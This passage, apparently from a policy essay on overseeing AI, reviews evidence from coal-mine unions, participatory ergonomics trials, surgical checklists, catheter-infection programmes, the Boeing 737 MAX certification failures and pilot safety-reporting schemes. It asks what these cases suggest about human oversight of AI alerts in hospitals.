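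A union at the mine also has little control over federal rules. In 2024 MSHA issued a rule on silica, a dust that damages miners' lungs. The National Mining Association (NMA), the industry's lobby group, led plaintiffs in asking a federal appeals court to suspend the rule's deadlines. The NMA's *MINE Update 2025 Issue 28* (2025) reports that the court did so in April 2025. The association was also pressing Congress and the administration to change the rule.

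Companies can also get close to the regulator through cooperation. The Metallurgical Coal Producers Association (2026) announced that it had signed an alliance with MSHA on miner safety at its annual conference in May 2026. Such an alliance may well prevent accidents, but the theory suggests that somebody independent should monitor it. Independent monitoring is even more necessary where companies do the checking themselves, as when Boeing staff certified aircraft for the regulator.

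### Miners protect themselves

The main reason to doubt that these results apply to AI is that in mines, the workers themselves get hurt. Under their contract, the committee acts on conditions that endanger "the lives and bodies of the Employees", and a miner may refuse work that is unusually and immediately dangerous "to himself". A nurse with the same contract could refuse to work beside a faulty machine, but could not use the contract to stop an AI tool that endangers only patients.

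Adding patients to the wording would be easy, but it would be harder to give nurses as strong a motive as miners, who fear for their own lives. Most nurses care a great deal about their patients, but that is a weaker safeguard, especially on a busy shift.

A nurses' union would therefore be a less reliable third party than a miners' union. Hospitals could give the role to a patients' group, or to an insurer that pays when patients are harmed. Ayres and Braithwaite cite research in which insurers pushed for strict product standards because such standards reduced their losses.

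Deaths, the best measure in the mines, would also be harder to count for AI systems. A mining company must notify MSHA within 15 minutes of realising that someone has died in an accident, but if a patient dies after an AI system misses sepsis, the death may look like an ordinary result of the illness. The evidence from the mines applies more directly to operators who share the danger, such as a factory worker who supervises a robot arm from within its reach.

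## Trials in kitchens, offices and hospitals

Researchers can't randomly assign unions to coal mines, so hidden differences between mines may always explain part of the result. They can test smaller changes more fairly in a cluster-randomised trial, drawing lots to decide which workplaces try something new and which carry on as before. With enough workplaces, the two groups should have about the same mix of good managers and dangerous jobs.

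Finnish and Dutch researchers have run such trials on participatory ergonomics, in which workers identify what strains their bodies and design the remedies. As in the mines, the workers suffer if the remedies fail, so they have a strong reason to design them well.

### Seven changes per kitchen

Kitchen work is hard on the body. Dishwashing alone can mean long spells of bending, twisting, lifting and gripping. Haukka, Leino-Arjas and colleagues (2008), in *A randomised controlled trial on whether a participatory ergonomics intervention could prevent musculoskeletal disorders*, studied 504 workers in 119 municipal kitchens in four Finnish cities. The kitchens served places such as schools, nurseries and homes for the elderly. The researchers randomly assigned 59 kitchens to the ergonomics programme and 60 to a control group.

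The programme offered 28 hours of workshops over about a year. Workers first learned how muscles and joints work and how to analyse their own tasks. They then had a month to study their kitchen and develop ideas. After that, they chose their main targets and planned the changes. Six further workshops rotated between kitchens so that staff could see each other's solutions. A researcher gave advice, but the workers identified the problems and made the changes together with managers and technical staff.

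The programme kitchens made 402 changes that the researchers judged significant for strain or safety, almost seven per kitchen. The control kitchens made 80 on their own initiative. About two fifths of the changes in the programme kitchens were to working methods and the organisation of work. Others introduced new tools or package sizes, or removed doorsteps.

Every three months during the programme and for a year afterwards, workers reported pain in seven parts of the body, muscle fatigue and sick leave. At least 92% responded each time. Haukka and colleagues found no systematic difference between the groups on any of these measures, and some individual comparisons favoured the control kitchens. Workers in the programme did not find their work physically lighter, and they ended up less satisfied with their jobs than the control group.

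Two of the cities were reorganising their food services at the time. That affected both groups, so it cannot explain the result by itself, but workshops on top of a reorganisation may have been too much. Workers who had learned to notice strain may also have reported more of it. The most convincing explanation is that the changes were too small. The kitchens had to pay for them out of their normal budgets, and some needed expensive equipment or rebuilding. The workers had no influence over the kitchen's basic design or the amount of work. In about a third of the kitchens in both groups, the number of portions went up during the study.

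So these workers had a lot of say, but only over small matters, much like the Scandinavian safety committees that had little influence over the pace of work or the number of staff.

### Plans that stayed on paper

Stay@Work, a larger Dutch trial, covered 3,047 workers in 37 departments at a railway company, an airline, a steel company and a university with its hospital. Nineteen of the departments were in the programme. Workers were much less involved than in the Finnish trial. Each working group had up to eight workers and at least one manager who could make decisions, and it met for six hours with an ergonomist. The group picked the three worst causes of back and neck pain, thought of remedies and agreed on a few to introduce within three months.

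Driessen, Proper and colleagues (2011) report in *The effectiveness of participatory ergonomics to prevent low-back and neck pain* that, after a year, back and neck pain were no less common in the programme departments than in the others. The programme did not prevent new pain or help people recover from neck pain. Workers in the programme departments who already had back pain had 41% higher odds of recovering, but allowing for chance, the true figure could be anywhere from 1% to 96%. With this many comparisons, one could easily look significant by luck.

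The main problem was that most of the groups' plans were not fully carried out. In *Process evaluation of a participatory ergonomics programme to prevent low back pain* (Driessen, Proper and colleagues, 2010), the groups chose 66 remedies. Four months after the meeting, the members responsible for them reported that 34% were in place, 26% were partly in place and 40% were not in place. Members of the same group sometimes disagreed about whether a remedy existed. When the researchers asked the other workers, only 26% of the answers confirmed that a remedy was in place, and more than a third were "don't know".

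The remedies were also cautious. The groups had to consider cost, complexity and whether a remedy was feasible within three months. Of the 66 remedies, 21 only tried to make people more aware of ergonomics, and just seven changed how a department organised its work. Departments with heavy physical work mostly asked for physical changes, such as lifting aids or redesigned workstations, but only 16% of these changes were fully in place. The financial crisis of 2008 may have made employers reluctant to pay.

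Group members rated the process above 7 out of 10, while colleagues who had noticed at least one remedy rated the method 5.6. As with the Canadian safety committees, members' satisfaction was a poor indicator of results.

A further analysis, *Participatory ergonomics to reduce exposure to psychosocial and physical risk factors* (Driessen, Proper and colleagues), covers working conditions after six months. Workers in the programme departments rated their influence over their work 0.29 points higher on a scale from 8 to 32. They also had 86% higher odds of reporting working in awkward postures. About a third of the workers had dropped out by then. Driessen and colleagues consider both effects too small to matter.

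Neither trial included a group of workplaces where managers or experts designed the remedies. The trials therefore show that these two programmes achieved little, but not that anyone else would have done better. *A Systematic Review of Workplace Interventions to Rehabilitate Musculoskeletal Disorders* summarises a Norwegian trial from 2002 that came closer to that comparison. The trial offered ergonomics training to industrial workers together with their supervisor, to workers alone, or to managers and supervisors alone. After a year, none of the three versions had a significant effect on the workers' complaints, so the trial cannot show whose participation matters.

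### Less burnout, but no fewer errors

These results are fairly typical. *Effects of participatory organizational interventions on mental health and work performance* (Sakuraya, Iida and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 reports of cluster-randomised trials in which workers helped plan changes at their workplace, and pooled the eight whose results could be combined. Mental health improved by 0.04 standard deviations, which is tiny compared with how much people ordinarily differ and could have been due to chance. The effect on work performance was 0.01.

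All 14 trials had a high risk of bias, largely because workers rated their own health or performance. People often judge a scheme generously after putting work into it, so their ratings may have made the benefits look larger than they were. Sakuraya and colleagues think such flaws may instead have hidden real benefits, which is also possible.

A trial in Danish preschools had a better result on a more reliable measure, the municipal register of absences. Managers and staff representatives at 44 preschools chose their own changes over about two years, with help from a consultant. Staff there took less short-term sick leave than staff at 34 control preschools. The programme lasted much longer than the Dutch one and gave each workplace more support. But this is one of several favourable results among many null ones, so it would be risky to conclude that time and support made the difference.

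A trial in 34 American primary care clinics is more relevant to AI oversight, because it also looked at harm to patients. Clinics in the programme chose their own improvements to communication, workflow or other matters that concerned their clinicians. Clinician burnout fell, but quality of care and the number of medical errors did not change significantly. Changes that improve work for staff evidently don't always make care safer.

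### A surgical checklist in eight hospitals

The best-known safety rule in hospitals is the World Health Organization's surgical checklist. The surgical team stops at three points (before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room) and confirms 19 items aloud. The items include the patient's identity, the site of the operation, the timing of antibiotics and the number of sponges used. Like a rule for overseeing AI, the checklist requires busy people to pause and check things, and the harm falls on someone else if they don't.

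*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a trial of the checklist in one to four operating rooms at each of eight hospitals around the world. The death rate almost halved. A much larger test followed in Ontario. From July 2010, the province's health ministry required hospitals to publish how often they used a checklist, and hospitals across the province had adopted one by that September. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compares operations in the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with those in the three months after.

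| | Eight hospitals, 2007–2008 | Ontario, 101 hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or operations before | 3,733 | 109,341 |
| Patients or operations after | 3,955 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5%, then 0.8% | 0.71%, then 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0%, then 7.0% | 3.86%, then 3.82% |
| Source of the data on complications | Trained data collectors | Administrative records |

Neither of the changes in Ontario was statistically significant, but the checklist may still have helped. If the fall in deaths from 0.71% to 0.65% was real, about 60 fewer patients died in those three months. The odds of death fell by an estimated 9%, and the true change could be anything from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. A reduction of nearly half is far outside that range.

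More patients went home the same day in Ontario (61%) than in the eight hospitals (about 10%), but this does not explain the gap. The death rate among Ontario's inpatients started at 1.71%, close to that of the eight hospitals, and fell only to 1.58%.

The complication records are a bigger worry. Among Ontario's same-day patients, the odds of a complication appeared to more than double after hospitals introduced the checklist. The checklist probably didn't cause this. A change in how hospitals recorded complications seems more plausible. As in the mines, deaths are the more reliable basis for comparison.

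### What changed in the eight hospitals

Haynes and colleagues also checked whether each patient received six basic safety measures, such as antibiotics at the right time and a sponge count. The share who received all six rose from 34.2% to 56.7%. Complications did not fall most at the hospitals where that share rose most, as they should have if the checklist worked by making staff carry out these measures. Hospitals 1 to 4 are in rich countries.

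| Hospital | All six measures, before | All six, after | Complications, before | Complications, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.1% | 94.2% | 11.6% | 7.0% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 55.3% | 7.8% | 6.3% |
| 3 | 30.8% | 51.0% | 13.5% | 9.7% |
| 4 | 67.1% | 63.7% | 7.5% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 5.5% |
| 6 | 1.4% | 18.1% | 10.1% | 9.7% |
| 7 | 46.7% | 92.1% | 12.4% | 8.0% |
| 8 | 0.0% | 51.7% | 6.1% | 3.6% |

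Hospital 5 improved the most, although none of its patients received all six measures, probably because its rate of correctly timed antibiotics rose from 30% to 96%. Its wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. Hospital 1's result is harder to explain, because its complications fell by two fifths even though it already carried out nearly all the measures. The team briefings, which nobody could measure, may have helped, or the cause may have been something other than the checklist.

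One possible explanation is the Hawthorne effect, in which people work more carefully because they know someone is studying them. Haynes and colleagues found the same result whether or not a data collector was in the operating room, but the teams may still have known about the project when the collector was away. The study also compared each hospital only with its own recent past, so a background trend could have affected the result. However, the study lasted less than a year, which left little time for such a trend, and the overall result held when the researchers left out any one hospital.

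In the four rich-country hospitals, the published percentages correspond to about 18 deaths before the checklist and 11 after it, a difference that could be due to chance. Ontario's small change in deaths is therefore less of a contradiction than it appears from the headline figures, although complications did fall significantly in the rich-country hospitals.

Later research has not settled whether the surgical checklist reduces complications. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist* reviewed 25 studies and found inconsistent improvement. None of the 13 studies in a more recent review, *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, assigned the checklist at random.

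### Ticking the box

Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* covers an editorial by Lucian Leape of Harvard on the Ontario study, and its headline is a fair comment on these figures. Even in the eight hospitals, where a local leader championed the checklist, more than two fifths of patients did not receive all six basic measures. The two figures measure different things, but a team can run through the checklist and still miss a step, so a high rate of reported use is weak evidence of safety.

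If Ontario's teams often rushed through the list, the study measured the effect of requiring a checklist rather than the effect of the checklist itself. Urbach and colleagues acknowledge this and cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed a mandatory checklist in only 39% of operations. Compared with the period before the checklist, the odds of death were 77% lower for patients with a completed checklist, and no lower for those with a partial one or none.

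The checklist should not be credited with all of that, because staff probably skip it most often when a patient is in immediate danger. *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, for example, reports that staff at a Nepalese neurosurgical centre did not fill it in for 38% of emergency operations. Patients with a complete checklist may therefore have been at lower risk to begin with. The TREWS study of sepsis alerts had a similar selection effect.

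Some of the checklist's supporters, including leaders of the Canadian rollout, rejected the Ontario study altogether. In a reply published by Longwoods, they criticised its methods and conclusions and feared that the study would harm patients. They knew the rollout well but also had a stake in its success.

### Infections in Michigan and England

A second pair of studies concerns central venous catheters, tubes that carry drugs or fluids into a large vein and can let bacteria into the blood. Intensive care units in Michigan introduced a set of practices to prevent these infections. The Incidental Economist's *Why didn't checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* quotes a fall in the mean rate from 7.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. A catheter-day is one day with a catheter for one patient. The rate fell by 82%, although the researchers' statistical model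 put the reduction at up to 66%.

From 2009 to 2011, England ran a national programme to reach the same infection rate of 1.4. Staff were to disinfect the skin with chlorhexidine, cover the patient with full sterile drapes, avoid the vein in the groin and remove catheters as early as possible. Infection rates in adult units fell by 60%, according to *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*.

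*‘Matching Michigan’*, the study of the English programme, describes how units joined in four groups at different times. The units were not assigned to groups at random, but the staggered start still allows a useful check. If the programme causes the fall in infections, they should drop faster in units that have joined than in units still waiting. Michigan's researchers compared units with their own past, so they could not separate the programme's effect from a general improvement in this way.

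*'Matching Michigan'* concludes that the fall was probably part of a wider improvement in hospital infection rates. If so, some of Michigan's fall may have had a similar cause. The practices themselves may still work. English hospitals could have adopted many of them before the programme arrived, which would make the programme look ineffective even though the practices had prevented infections.

English units also varied greatly in how they detected, diagnosed and reported infections, so part of the fall may have come from differences in how they counted cases. In response, specialists began collaborating in 2011 to create a standardised national surveillance system.

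### Did the rules fail because they came from above?

The Incidental Economist contrasts Ontario's disappointing result with Michigan's success. A popular explanation for the difference is that staff follow rules they have chosen and resist rules imposed on them. Urbach and colleagues themselves suggest that teams may use a checklist less well when they have no choice.

The studies give this explanation little support. The checklist in the eight hospitals also came from a central team, which wrote it from the World Health Organization's guidelines. Each hospital translated it where necessary and adjusted it to its routines, and local staff introduced it to the operating rooms within a month. This gave the hospitals some say over how to apply the checklist, but far less than writing it would have.

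Ontario also allowed local variation. Of the 92 hospitals that supplied a copy of their checklist, 79 used a Canadian version, 4 used the World Health Organization's and 9 had customised their own. Results did not differ substantially by type of checklist. This is a weak test because only nine hospitals had customised their checklists, and Urbach and colleagues do not report whether nurses or surgeons had helped.

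Hospitals that adopted the checklist early, before public reporting began, were presumably more enthusiastic than those that waited, but Urbach and colleagues found no greater benefit among them. In England, infections fell sharply under a national programme, which would be strange if central rules were bound to fail. Given the wider trend, little of the fall can be credited to the programme, but the programme didn't prevent it.

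Support for staff is a more plausible explanation for the different results in Ontario and the eight hospitals. Each of the eight had a local leader, management backing and information about its own weak points, and the researchers visited every site. Ontario did not require team training, though 97 of its 101 hospitals ran some kind of educational programme. Urbach and colleagues note that other studies with large benefits had combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a much longer set of checks. Good training might therefore achieve much of what people hope to gain by having staff help write the rule.

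### The missing comparison

None of these hospital studies compared a rule that staff wrote with one that managers wrote. Research on workplace safety in general has not provided that comparison either. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Occupational safety and health interventions* (2025) summarises 53 reviews of safety measures, but its list of types of measure has no separate category for worker participation. Few studies measured harm directly, and only three of 90 evaluations of safety training counted accidents or injuries.

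A new Australian trial may help answer part of the question. In *Implementation of a Participatory Ergonomics Intervention*, Condie, Weale and colleagues (2026) plan to compare a participatory programme with ordinary risk management in the online order departments of a large retailer. They note that few studies have examined how managers' readiness to act affects such programmes. That readiness might have mattered more than anything the working groups discussed in the Dutch trial, where so many remedies were never put in place.

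A hospital could run the missing comparison by randomly assigning some wards to rewrite their protocol for AI alerts and others to receive one from management. Both groups would need the same training and staff time, or the trial would again fail to separate the effect of participation from the effect of support. Deaths would be too rare to reveal a difference, since more than 200,000 operations in Ontario were not enough to distinguish a 9% reduction in the odds of death from chance. The hospital would learn more by planting false alerts and missed cases in simulated shifts and counting how many the staff on each ward caught.

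## Boeing staff who certified aircraft for the regulator

Some engineers at the American aircraft maker Boeing check whether their employer's designs meet safety law, and their approval counts as the government's. This is delegation, the highest of the four degrees of say. The kitchen workers and surgical teams in the trials described earlier could change how they worked, but they could not approve anything on a regulator's behalf. Delegation failed badly with the 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

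Pilots, not the engineers, operated the aircraft and had to step in when the flight-control software that contributed to both crashes went wrong. Most pilots did not know the software existed.

### How the delegation works

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of every American-made airliner before it enters service. For more than 50 years it has let people in the industry do some of this work. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation, gives the usual reasons: the FAA has limited staff, and a manufacturer's engineers know its products best, especially as aircraft become more complex. Under this arrangement, company staff are meant to handle well-understood, low-risk designs so that the FAA's specialists can concentrate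 on new or critical ones. Regulators in other countries also delegate.

The FAA originally appointed individual engineers to certify aircraft on its behalf. They worked for a manufacturer or as consultants and dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under a programme created in 2005 and fully in place by 2009, the FAA authorises a whole company, which can choose and manage the engineers itself. At the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing's engineers in this role were called authorised representatives. Boeing paid and supervised them, and its managers and advisers acted as intermediaries between them and the FAA's specialists, partly to reduce the number of questions the specialists had to answer.

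Boeing had about 1,500 authorised representatives. The FAA office that oversaw them had 42 staff according to one official review and 45 according to another, and only about half were engineers. That is more than 60 representatives for each FAA engineer. According to one of the reviews, by an international panel of aviation authorities, only six of the engineers were senior.

These numbers alone do not prove that the FAA delegated too much. US airlines flew more than 10 million flights a year from 2010 to 2018, and only one passenger died in an accident during that whole period. But most of the aircraft they flew were designs the FAA had approved before the 2005 programme, so this record is weak evidence that the programme was safe. Boeing developed the 787 and the 737 MAX under the programme, and the FAA had to ground both. Accident investigators found that Boeing had not considered the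 worst effects of a battery fire on the 787 and that the FAA had failed to notice.

### Software that pushed the nose down

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If that sensor failed, MCAS could repeatedly push the nose down when it wasn't too high.

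Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for a US Air Force refuelling tanker. It used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and pilots could stop it by pulling back on the stick.

On the 737 MAX, Boeing relied on the pilots instead. It assumed that they would treat an unwanted activation like a runaway stabiliser, a fault they knew from training, and deal with it within four seconds, the time given in FAA guidance. But a failed sensor also set off several other alarms, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, found that Boeing had not tested how pilots would cope with all of them at once. The international panel looked for studies to support the FAA's guidance on reaction times and found none, so Boeing's mistake came partly from the regulator's own guidance.

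Boeing also had evidence against the assumption. In a simulator session in November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and found the result "catastrophic". Test pilots probably react faster than most pilots, so even this single result should at least have prompted more tests.

### What the FAA did not know

Boeing had a strong financial reason to play down MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders, so the requirement would have cost Boeing at least $200 million.

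At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing staff agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called speed trim. According to the minutes, emphasising a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed with the plan. Boeing later told the House Transportation Committee that the team had simply decided to keep the name MCAS, but the minutes show that the team meant to use the name only inside the company.

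In March 2016 Boeing redesigned MCAS so that the software could act at lower speeds and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far as before. Hours after managers approved the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who gave permission did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash.

Boeing says that it told the FAA about the wider operating range many times and that FAA staff saw the new version at work on test flights. This is compatible with the committee's account. The FAA missed the significance of the change partly because its test pilots, who knew about it, did not tell their colleagues in charge of pilot training or of overseeing Boeing.

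Meanwhile, the FAA was delegating more of the certification work to Boeing. In 2013 it had delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification plans, and by November 2016 the figure was 79 of 91. At first the FAA kept responsibility for approving the two safety analyses most relevant to MCAS. In December 2016 it accepted one and delegated its approval to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected the other because some information needed correcting, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing. The FAA certified the plane that March.

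Much of this was within the rules. Boeing had no legal duty to pass on the ten-second result, and at least four authorised representatives who knew about it did not. In a draft review after the first crash, FAA staff found gaps in what Boeing had told them about MCAS but no breaches of the regulations. Claims Journal (2020) reports that the Transportation Department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, found that Boeing had withheld key information about MCAS. In a later audit, covered in AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*, the same office concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, which had still led to a "significant misunderstanding" of the software.

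### The engineers who asked

At least two Boeing engineers raised the right questions before the plane entered service. In December 2015 one of them, who was also an authorised representative, asked colleagues whether the failure of a single sensor could make MCAS malfunction. In June 2016 a test pilot reported that MCAS had worked against attempts to trim the plane (adjust its balance). The engineer who had asked about the sensor studied the flight data and asked for a closer look.

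When an engineer asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, a colleague wrongly reassured them that MCAS would shut down immediately. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it wasn't, except that a pilot could fight the software and over time end up with the plane badly out of trim. In both crashes, the pilots fought repeated activations until they could no longer recover.

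A meeting on 22 June 2016 settled the matter. According to the minutes, there was "no real requirement violation", and a faulty sensor was no reason to redesign the software. Boeing made minor changes and decided against further flight tests. The representative did not report these concerns to the FAA. The chief project engineer, who had approved the more powerful version in March, later told investigators that he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had needed more than 10 seconds to react.

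Boeing's test pilots were particularly dismissive of the engineer's concerns. They had more experience flying the plane than anyone else in the discussion, but they were also exceptionally skilled and knew that MCAS existed. An airline pilot could face several alarms at once with no idea what was moving the stabiliser. For the same reason, a hospital testing a rule for AI alerts should include nurses who have never used the system, not only those who helped to introduce it.

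In another case, a representative more clearly failed the FAA. The 737 MAX was supposed to alert pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but in August 2017 Boeing realised that the alert did not work on most of the fleet. Although the alert was not critical to safety, it was part of the design that the FAA had approved, so every plane needed a working one. The representative accepted Boeing's plan to postpone the repair until 2020 and did not inform the FAA. By the first crash, Boeing had knowingly delivered about 200 planes with the fault.

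### Three routes of capture

The House Transportation Committee blames regulatory capture for the FAA's weak oversight. Its evidence points to three different routes, which call for different remedies.

The most obvious problem is that the FAA depended on Boeing to say which parts of the plane were new and which were risky. It is hard to ask good questions about a system that the manufacturer has presented as a small change to an old one. The project's files contained 88 "issue papers" about features of the plane, none of them specifically about MCAS. An FAA employee compared meetings with Boeing to turning up "to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". More experienced staff at the regulator would help, as would requiring the company to disclose what it knows.

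Employers can also put pressure on the staff who certify their aircraft. Managers of the 737 MAX programme kept a countdown clock in their conference room. When Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives in 2016, 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the results to the committee. Two former leaders of the programme told investigators that they knew of the survey but did not consider undue pressure a significant issue.

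The survey is alarming, but it doesn't show that pressure caused the MCAS failure. The committee describes messages about the faulty sensor in which colleagues reassure each other and nobody threatens anyone. Pressure can also work without threats, since people who know that a redesign would delay the project may be too ready to believe it is unnecessary.

The last route is a shared outlook, in which the regulator and the company come to see problems the same way. Boeing's engineers asked whether MCAS broke a requirement, and the FAA asked much the same in its draft review after the first crash. Both organisations accepted the four-second assumption. FAA managers also overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour on rudder cable protection for the 737 MAX and lightning protection for the 787.

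In a survey of FAA safety staff that ended in February 2020, 56% of respondents in the aircraft certification service thought outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions, and 54% thought the FAA did not delegate appropriately. Only a quarter of the invited safety staff replied, so the results may overstate the discontent. It is also hard to tell whether a manager agrees with Boeing or is giving in to pressure from it.

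After the crashes, the FAA ran simulator tests of how fast pilots reacted to an MCAS failure to decide whether the plane could fly again. An investigation by the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" those tests.

### Involvement or dependence?

Boeing engineers spotted the software's two main weaknesses, its reliance on one sensor and its repeated activation, more than two years before the first crash. The FAA's small team probably would not have found them without help. Excluding company engineers from certification would therefore have removed the people most likely to see the danger.

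Their dependence on Boeing is a more convincing explanation for what went wrong. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both arrangements told The Seattle Times that representatives used to know they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, but that this check was gone. The international panel found that Boeing's internal procedures prevented representatives from freely raising concerns with the FAA. The FAA had seen a conflict of interest before it certified the 737 MAX. In a December 2015 settlement, it barred the two most senior people in Boeing's certification unit from advocating for the company.

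But more independence might not have been enough. The engineer who asked about the sensor may have believed the colleagues who said it was safe. Even someone who had a secure job and could contact the FAA directly might not have reported a worry that the test pilots considered settled. The older arrangement also had flaws. The FAA once took more than three years to remove an individual representative whose work it had come to distrust. The reviews of the 737 MAX did not measure whether company engineers made fewer mistakes when the FAA appointed them.

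A duty to report would have covered both possibilities. If representatives had been required to tell the FAA about every serious safety question, including those their colleagues considered closed, the FAA could have judged the answers for itself. But it would have needed enough engineers to read the reports.

In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the plane, three FAA unions warned about this in a report to the head of aircraft certification, which criticised plans to rely more on audits after approval. They argued that it "contradicts human nature" to assume that a company with a lot of money at stake will always judge its own designs correctly. The unions had an interest in protecting their members' work, but they were right about the risk. They could only advise, though under tripartism they might have had the power to act on it.

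Boeing's engineers had formal authority but depended on their employer. Airline pilots had no say at all, because Boeing and the FAA had taken MCAS, the software the pilots had to correct, out of their manual. The disaster therefore can't be blamed on giving operators too much say.

### The 2020 law

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that move the flight controls without a command from the pilot. Before delegating approval of a critical design feature, the FAA must check the assumptions about how people will respond. These requirements directly address two of the main failures in the MCAS case.

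The law also gives company representatives more protection. The FAA must approve each new representative, the company may not stop them from talking to the agency, and managers who interfere with their work can face fines. But the company still employs them. A whistleblower report from the Senate Commerce Committee describes an FAA investigation into continuing undue pressure at Boeing. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the same law reported that Boeing had reorganised its certification unit and made retaliation harder. However, managers could still retaliate, particularly through pay and the order of layoffs.

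### The door plug and the return of delegation

In January 2024 a panel flew off a nearly new Alaska Airlines 737 MAX mid-flight, but nobody died. The panel, called a door plug, filled an opening for an emergency exit that the airline did not need. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug for a repair and closed it without putting back the four bolts that held it in place.

This fault arose in production, not design. It complicates the argument against delegation because the FAA's own staff had certified this plane as safe to fly, having taken over the final check of every new 737 MAX in 2019. An independent inspector at the end of the line can easily miss a problem with bolts hidden behind a cabin wall. Catching that error required someone to look during the work or a worker to report it.

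After examining the 737 MAX certification, the DOT Office of Inspector General (2024) reviewed the FAA's oversight of Boeing's factories. It found that weak processes and systems limited the FAA's ability to identify and resolve production problems. The FAA was also still struggling to handle allegations of undue pressure, this time in manufacturing. The report made 16 recommendations.

Since then the FAA has returned much of the authority it had withdrawn. The FAA (2025) renewed Boeing's general authorisation for three years from June 2025. From 29 September it also let the company issue airworthiness certificates, the final confirmation that an individual plane is safe, for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. Boeing and the FAA took turns issuing them, switching each week. The FAA (2026) then allowed Boeing to issue them for all new planes of both types from 20 July 2026. Funk (2026) reports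 in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* that the FAA has also raised the production limit it imposed after the door-plug accident from 38 aircraft a month to 47.

The FAA based its decision on eight months in which its inspectors and Boeing's staff found production quality to be comparable. The two sides worked in alternating weeks, which was a fairly good test because both were checking planes from the same factories in the same period. But Boeing's staff knew that the FAA was comparing them, and they may behave differently now that the comparison is over. Both sides could also have missed the same faults, just as the FAA missed the one with the door plug.

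The FAA says its inspectors can now spend more time on problems earlier in production. This makes sense because the missing bolts would have been much easier to see before the cabin wall was installed. But the test was of finished planes, so it provides no evidence about whether Boeing's engineers can now judge a new design independently.

### Pilots who report their own errors

On the evening before the first crash, a different crew flew the same plane and MCAS pushed its nose down in the same way. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit worked out what was happening and told the others to cut power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain wrote down several warnings but did not mention the stabiliser or how the crew had dealt with it, so the next crew took off without that information.

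Airlines in the United States collect this kind of knowledge through aviation safety action programmes, in which pilots report hazards and mistakes, including their own. American Airlines started the first in 1994, and many airlines now run similar programmes for mechanics, dispatchers and cabin crew. A panel with one member each from the FAA, the airline and the union reviews every report. The members try to agree on whether to accept it and what should happen next, such as extra training for the pilot or a change to a confusing procedure. If they cannot agree about a possible violation, the FAA's member decides.

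Pilots whose reports the panel accepts are largely safe from punishment by the FAA, and normally from discipline by the airline. This protection gives pilots a reason to admit honest mistakes, but it does not cover anyone who deliberately disregarded safety, committed a crime, was under the influence of drugs or alcohol, or lied in the report.

Unlike Boeing's representatives, the union's member does not answer to company managers for a decision. The panel also has a much narrower task. It judges individual events and can recommend rule changes, but it does not approve aircraft or write regulations. Pilots therefore contribute their knowledge without gaining the power to relax the rules they must follow.

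The programmes clearly produce information. Many reports concern errors the FAA would otherwise never have heard of, such as a wrong setting that the crew noticed in time. It is much less clear how many accidents the programmes have prevented. According to FAA figures cited by the House Transportation Committee, deaths per 100 million passengers on American commercial flights fell by 95% in the two decades before 2018. The programmes spread during that time, but airlines also got better warning systems and improved their training, so the programmes can't account for the whole decline.

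Between 2006 and 2008, pilots' programmes at several large airlines, including Delta and American, lapsed after unions and managers fell out over discipline. These lapses might have provided a better test if fatal crashes had not already been so rare that a gap of a year or two could not have shown up in the accident figures. The number of reports cannot be used instead, because of reporting bias. The lapses do show that such a scheme depends on trust, and that either side can stop it.

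Reports are also useful only if someone acts on them. In 2009 the Transportation Department's inspector general said the programmes were potentially valuable, but that the FAA was not combining the reports to look for national trends. Vague guidance also left room for abuse, for instance by employees who treated the programmes as a general amnesty.

A hospital could set up a similar panel for AI, where nurses would report alerts they had wrongly ignored or followed. The panel would need a fourth member to represent patients, because nurses, unlike pilots, do not share the danger.

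## German works councils and the right to refuse consent

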